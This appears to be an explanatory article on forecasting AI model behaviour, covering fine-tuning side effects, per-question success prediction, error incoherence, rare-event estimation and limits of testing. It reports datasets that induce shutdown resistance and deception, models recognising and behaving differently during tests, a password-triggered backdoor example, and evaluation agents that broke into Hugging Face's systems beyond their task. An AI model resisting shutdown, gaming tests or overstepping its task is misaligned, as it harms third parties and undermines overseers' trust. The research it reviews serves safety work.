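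The account also explains why the teacher and student usually have to start as the same model, because different models represent the same animal by different directions. In the open models that Blank and colleagues studied, subliminal learning occurred only with low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) notes that the effect also appears reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but OpenAI doesn't publish how its service fine-tunes them.

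### Predicting a shift from activations

Blank and colleagues could make their forecast because they knew the teacher's instruction. A developer who receives only a dataset has to predict its effect from the data itself. Anthropic's persona vectors, published in 2025, are an attempt to do this for traits such as evil. Each vector is a direction in a model's activations. To find the one for evil, researchers run the model with instructions to be evil and with instructions to be kind, and subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first. They can then score a dataset before training by how far the activations for its responses lie along this direction. A higher score should mean a larger shift towards the trait.

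This works only if the direction keeps its meaning as training continues. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support, since it found that these directions form early in a model's first stage of training and can still steer the finished assistant. But Li and colleagues found that a direction linked to harm in one fine-tuned model could have the opposite effect in another.

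Wang and colleagues tried to predict the effect of training data without starting from a named trait. They average the activations that the data produce in the original model, multiply the average by a number α, and add the result to the model's activations while asking it test questions. The answers are supposed to resemble those the model would give after training on the data. The table shows how often one model named each target as its favourite.

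| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method predicted the direction of three changes and came close to the size of two. It was badly wrong about New York City, whose rate also fell to 0.8% after training on ordinary data. Wang and colleagues call the predictions reliable, but they tried values of α from 0 to 8 and reported the best result. Someone forecasting an unknown outcome couldn't choose α this way. The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning.

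### Forecasting the results of fine-tuning

*TuneAhead* (2026) forecasts whether fine-tuning will improve a model at its intended task, using dataset statistics and a short trial run. Side effects are harder to forecast because so many are possible.

*Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) poses this problem as more than 5,000 forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will increase a given failure more than fine-tuning it on harmless data would. To find the answers, the team fine-tuned the models and tested them on multiple-choice items, each with one misaligned option.

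Their forecaster uses four numbers, all available before the model trains on the new data:

- α, how often this kind of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs
- γ, how consistently the dataset pushes towards this failure, according to language models that inspect it
- B, the largest such score across all the kinds of failure
- b, how often the model already chooses the misaligned option

A logistic regression turns these into a probability p:

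log(p / (1 − p)) = c₀ + c₁α + c₂γ + c₃B + c₄b

The constants c₀ to c₄ come from the earlier runs. For the test, Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable models and a set of datasets. The forecaster ranked a random case where the failure appeared above a random case where it didn't 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The most advanced language models scored 48% to 65% when asked directly. One of them reached 78.5% when given the four numbers, so most of the improvement in ranking came from the numbers.

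The probabilities were only moderately informative. About 22% of the test cases showed the failure, so always forecasting 22% would have given an average squared error of about 0.17, compared with the forecaster's 0.134. The forecaster also relied almost entirely on B, so it mostly detected datasets that were harmful in general and was less able to tell which failure would follow. All the datasets had about 1,000 examples, and the multiple-choice results may not match behaviour in open conversation. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspect examples, models did better on the multiple-choice questions in most cases, but the benefit in longer conversations was unclear.

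In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small datasets that look ordinary but cause at least one of eight unwanted behaviours. Machine-learning researchers then read a sample of 64 and guessed which behaviour each would cause. They were right 63% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many datasets caused several of the behaviours and any of them counted as correct.

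If only the intended behaviour counts as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57%, with 12.5% expected by chance. Most of the model's other correct answers were that the dataset would cause resistance to being shut down, which 67% of the datasets did. If unintended behaviours also count, always giving that answer would therefore have scored about 67%, slightly more than the researchers did.

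GPT-5.6 Sol did much worse when Chen and colleagues asked it directly whether a particular failure would appear, with an accuracy of 49% on a balanced set of cases. However, the forecaster in the study by Ye and colleagues only had to pick one of eight behaviours, given that each dataset caused at least one of them. The question Chen and colleagues asked is closer to what a developer needs to know.

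Side effects often carry over from one model to another, which makes forecasting from the data alone more plausible. Of the datasets that Ye and colleagues found using a model with 1.7 billion weights, 72% had the same effect on all five other models they tested. For datasets whose effects none of their AI judges had predicted, the figure was 53%. Some effects did not reappear when the team trained the same model on the same data again, so even a good forecast would have to be a probability.

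The effect of a dataset can also depend on what the model learned earlier. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) found that training on certain documents can link two behaviours, so that later fine-tuning on one also brings out the other. The link may not show until that fine-tuning, so two models could pass the same tests and still respond differently to the same new data. A forecaster who saw only the test results and the new data could not tell the models apart.

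## How far do tests predict behaviour on new tasks and in rare cases?

A model's answers to old questions can predict fairly well which new questions it will get right, without any knowledge of its mechanism or training data. Tests can also roughly predict failures too rare to have appeared during testing. Both kinds of prediction assume that the tests resemble the model's later use. They become unreliable when users ask for different things, when tasks get much longer, or when the model can distinguish tests from real use.

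### Predicting success on a single question

A model's average score is a poor predictor of whether it will answer a particular question correctly. If a model solves 80% of a set of maths problems, the average gives it an 80% chance of solving the easiest problem and the same chance of solving the hardest. Zhou and colleagues instead base the forecast for each question on what that question requires, in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*.

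One method uses a language model to score every question on 18 scales, which start at 0 and cover kinds of reasoning, areas of knowledge and other sources of difficulty. For example, a puzzle might ask where Sally will look for her marble after Anne moves it while Sally is away. This might score 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. Each question also has a nineteenth number for how hard its answer is to guess.

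The team ran 15 models on 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions whose demands on the other scales are no higher. If a model's logical reasoning ability is 2 and a question demands 4, the model will probably fail, however much it knows about the subject.

To make the forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained a surrogate model for each language model. Each surrogate was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote, and predicted success from the 19 numbers alone. The table shows how often the surrogates ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, where guessing scores 0.5, and the average gap between the predicted probabilities and the actual success rates. Both columns average over the 15 models, with more weight on the stronger ones.

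| What the surrogate had not seen | Ranking score | Gap in probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.84 | 1 point |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 2 points |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 4 points |

A second surrogate, a language model fine-tuned on the text of the questions, also scored 0.84 on familiar tasks. Its score fell to 0.79 on new tasks and dropped drastically on new benchmarks, presumably because it had learned details of wording that did not carry over to them.

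A forecaster can have a small gap in probabilities and still be unable to tell which questions the model will get right. Giving every familiar question the model's average score leaves almost no gap, but the ranking score is only 0.5, which is no better than chance. The surrogate's score of 0.75 means it puts one pair in four in the wrong order. That is accurate enough to help choose which of several models should receive a question, but not to rely on for one important answer.

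On new benchmarks, predictions lost the most accuracy for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute the decline to the training questions, which covered few combinations of high demands and included too few very hard problems. The best models still had a fair chance of success at level 5, the top of the range. The strongest model tested was OpenAI's o1, so forecasts for today's models would need even harder questions.

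A test's name is even less reliable for forecasting. Microsoft's summary of the *ADeLe* project notes that the same model can score above 90% on one test of "reasoning" and below 15% on another, because the second demands much more. A test can also become harder without requiring any new skill, for example if one question contains ten simple sums and every answer must be right.

### Consistent and inconsistent errors

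Because models usually sample their tokens, even a perfect forecaster could often give only a probability of success. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error changes from one answer to the next. They put each question to a model at least 30 times with different random seeds, and split the error into two parts:

average error = bias² + variance

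Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its individual answers differ from that average. Incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

Squared error is a simple example. Each answer is written as a list with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for every other option, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the correct list. Every wrong answer therefore has an error of 2.

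| Answers to one question | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same wrong option | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Half right, half on one wrong option | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% right, 10% on one wrong option | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

In these examples, incoherence equals the share of correct answers, so the most reliable model has the most incoherent errors. A rise in incoherence therefore means that a larger share of the remaining error is inconsistent, not that the model has become less reliable.

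Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about risky behaviour. Errors were more incoherent on questions that models reasoned about for longer. Difficulty might explain this, since harder questions take more reasoning, so the team divided the answers to each science question into a shorter and a longer half. The longer answers were substantially more incoherent but about equally accurate. Software repairs showed the same pattern when the team divided the runs by number of actions.

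Longer reasoning may accompany incoherence without causing it. A model that assigns similar probabilities to two answers could both write more and answer less consistently. The effect of a larger reasoning budget supports this explanation, since incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4 when the team increased the budget.

As Qwen3 models increased in size, up to 32 billion weights, their errors on easy general knowledge questions became less incoherent. On the hardest questions, incoherence stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As these transformers got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

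Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable systems on long tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their evidence comes mostly from tasks with a known right answer, where they believe the training objective was sound. They acknowledge that consistent errors could dominate when developers specify the objective badly.

The split matters for prediction because one earlier run is enough to reveal a consistent error, whereas an inconsistent error can only be predicted as a rate. Inconsistent errors are also easier to reduce, because averaging several answers divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. Hägele and colleagues confirmed this with averages of up to 32 answers. In the last row of the table, averaging nine answers would cut the variance from 0.18 to 0.02. But averaging can't correct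 an action that an agent has already taken and can't undo, such as deleting a file.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a dangerous failure has probability p on each use. The chance that n independent tests all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, or p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.03% (the 95% confidence limit), or 300 failures in a million uses. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests can't show this. Lowering the limit to one failure per million uses would take about three million tests without a failure. If one of the 10,000 tests had failed, the limit would be about 0.047%.

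This limit holds only if the tests are independent. If a tester produces 10,000 prompts by rewording the same 100 requests, the model may treat all the versions of a request alike. The 10,000 tests then provide little more evidence than 100 independent ones, and the limit rises to about 3%.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Recording only whether each test passed hides near misses. A model that refuses a dangerous request in the one answer a tester sees may still have a 1% chance of complying. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate this probability for each prompt, either from the probabilities of the tokens in a harmful answer or by sampling many answers. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest among many more prompts.

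The method comes from extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in a sample grow as the sample gets bigger. Jones and colleagues convert each prompt's probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p. For a common type of distribution, the share S of prompts that score above ψ eventually follows a straight line when plotted on a logarithmic scale:

log S = aψ + b

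They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to smaller shares.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a 0.01% chance of producing the harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 0.1% chance. −log p then falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. The straight line implies that it falls by a quarter of its remaining value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 0.6%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 2%.

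Jones and colleagues tested extreme value forecasts on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The extreme value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous kind of error, and they occurred in 34% of the extreme value forecasts and 72% of the bell curve forecasts.

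The advantage was larger for predicting how common high-risk prompts would be, with an average error of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with three to four for the bell curve. In a smaller but more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a telltale keyword. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would succeed more than half the time.

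A model can also be unsafe when no single prompt is very risky. The chance of at least one harmful answer to n prompts is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 63%. Forecasts of this overall chance based on 1,000 prompts were off by a factor of about 20 on average (1.3 powers of ten).

A forecast that is off by a factor of ten or a hundred can still distinguish a failure that will probably happen next week from one that probably won't happen this decade, though such an error would be unacceptable in most engineering. The forecasts extended to at most a thousand times the size of the test, while a popular service may receive billions of prompts. Because each line depends on only ten prompts, a different random test set can give a noticeably different forecast. A language model wrote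 the prompts, so they may not resemble what real users send.

### Estimating probabilities from the weights

All these methods infer a probability from a sample of runs. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to calculate it from the structure of the network instead. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, start from a rule that mathematicians already use informally: treat two quantities as independent unless there is an argument that they are related, and correct the estimate when someone finds one. For two events, the estimate and its correction are

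P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B) + covariance of A and B

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* describes a hypothetical catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The catastrophe has a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, so sampling it directly would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating the probabilities of the three conditions separately would take about three million.

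If two of the conditions in this example always occur together, the true probability is 10⁻¹², a million times higher than the estimate. Such an estimate is only as reliable as the search for correlations behind it. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether any general procedure can accept the sound arguments for a correction without also accepting spurious ones. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) explores a further requirement, that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors, since it should already have corrected any it could predict.

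In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods on trained transformers with one, two or four layers. They fed the models random text from a specified source, such as strings of Spanish tokens, and used each method to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's most probable output. The true probabilities, measured with more than four billion runs, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each method was limited to 65,536 runs, in which ordinary sampling would usually not find a single case.

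The independence method splits the model's final activations into two parts that are uncorrelated across the runs. It treats the parts as independent, so it can combine the first part from any run with the second part from any other. This turns 65,536 real sets of activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method estimates the token's probability as the share of these artificial sets that would produce it.

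Wu and Hilton compared the independence method with importance sampling, which searches for inputs that make the token more likely, tests those inputs more often, and reduces their weight to compensate. If the search makes an input 1,000 times as common, each time it produces the token counts as only a thousandth of an occurrence. Importance sampling gave better estimates than the independence method, and both beat ordinary sampling. Wu and Hilton are still interested in the independence method because importance sampling has to find an input that triggers the behaviour, which may be infeasible.

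Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that in this comparison Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to known true probabilities, which nobody would have in a real application. Parulekar and Liu also found that the independence method tends to overestimate the probability of rare events. Two quantities can be uncorrelated and still be dependent, for instance if both take extreme values on the same unusual inputs.

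Their alternative reaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token, copies them with small random changes, and repeats the process with a higher threshold. If a tenth of the activations pass each of six thresholds, the estimate is one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method beat the independence method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted for much more, the independence method could win because it tended to overestimate. The staged method still needs an assumption about which activations are normal for the model, and a wrong assumption biases the estimate.

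ARC's recent progress is on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives an algorithm that estimates the average output of plain networks with random weights, over random inputs, without running them. If a neuron's input u follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the average of max(0, u) is about 0.40, which can be worked out on paper. The algorithm carries such averages, along with variances and correlations, from one layer to the next. It first treats the activations as if they followed bell curves, then adds the most important corrections.

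The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares an estimation algorithm with sampling on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In theory, the algorithm reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In some cases it matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It also sometimes estimated, to within 30%, probabilities 100 times smaller than sampling could detect with the same amount of computation. In practice it was often slower than sampling, because the team had not tuned the program to its hardware.

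Training creates the kinds of correlation that this algorithm leaves out, so the result doesn't carry over to trained networks. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes to record the important correlations as training creates them, but it is far from doing so. Its *AlgZoo* says that matching the accuracy of sampling on one trained network with only 432 weights would be a major breakthrough.

If the approach did work on trained networks, it could help with failures that no search can find. One example is the network described earlier that misbehaves only when its input contains a secret password. If the password is 128 random bits, a random input has a 1 in 2¹²⁸ chance of containing it. An estimator that took into account how the network checks for the password could give this probability without having the password. The probability would be correct for random inputs, but it would not predict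 how often the network misbehaves when someone who has the password chooses the inputs.

### When the tests are not a fair sample

A model's failure rate depends on the mix of inputs it is given. Suppose a model fails on 1% of prompts of one kind and never fails on any others. If that kind makes up 1% of the test prompts, the overall failure rate in testing is one in 10,000. If it makes up 20% of prompts in real use, the same model fails on 20 in 10,000.

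A tester can allow for a limited difference between the requests in the tests and those in use. If no kind of request is more than 50 times as common in use as in the tests, the failure rate can't be more than 50 times as high. The limit of 0.03% from 10,000 tests without a failure then becomes 1.5%. The tests give no limit for kinds of request that never appear in them. Attackers look for such requests, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts do not cover people who change their prompts in response to the model.

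Small risks at each step add up over a long task. If an agent has a 0.03% chance of a serious error at each step, and the steps are independent, it has a 26% chance of making at least one in 1,000 steps. An agent could therefore pass ten thousand single-step tests and still fail in about a quarter of tasks that long. In real tasks, however, the steps aren't independent. An early mistake may lead the agent into situations that no single-step test contained, or the agent may notice the mistake and correct it. Only tests of whole tasks can show which happens more often, and they cost far more to run.

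Tests also lose value if a model recognises them and behaves differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported a rise in evaluation awareness from 2% to 20.6%. Suppose the higher figure is the share of tests that a model recognises and, in the worst case, that it always behaves well on those tests. Then only 7,940 of 10,000 tests are informative, and the sampling bound on the failure rate rises slightly, from 0.030% to 0.038%. If the model recognised 99% of the tests, 100 would be informative and the bound would be 3%.

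This calculation is reassuring only if a model recognises all kinds of tests about equally often. Tests of dangerous behaviour often involve contrived situations, so a model might recognise nearly all of them but hardly any ordinary tests. The average rate would then look harmless even though the most important tests were uninformative. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, and counting written mentions would miss those cases.

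### The Hugging Face incident

The predictions of earlier tests can be checked against a real failure. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. It seems unlikely that OpenAI had a specific forecast of such an attack, because it would probably have recognised the attack sooner if it had.

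A more general warning had come in February 2026, when OpenAI launched a model that it treated, as a precaution, as highly capable in cybersecurity. But a measure of ability shows only that a model could break into a system if it tried. Forecasting the incident would also have required tests that gave agents the opportunity to attack targets outside their task, to estimate how often they do so.

Even a good estimate of how one agent would behave might not have predicted the behaviour of a large group. METR's investigation, also published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. If each agent independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of going outside its task, a forecaster would expect one or two of the 1,200 to do so. Agents that can influence one another may fail together, and tests of single agents can't measure how likely that is.
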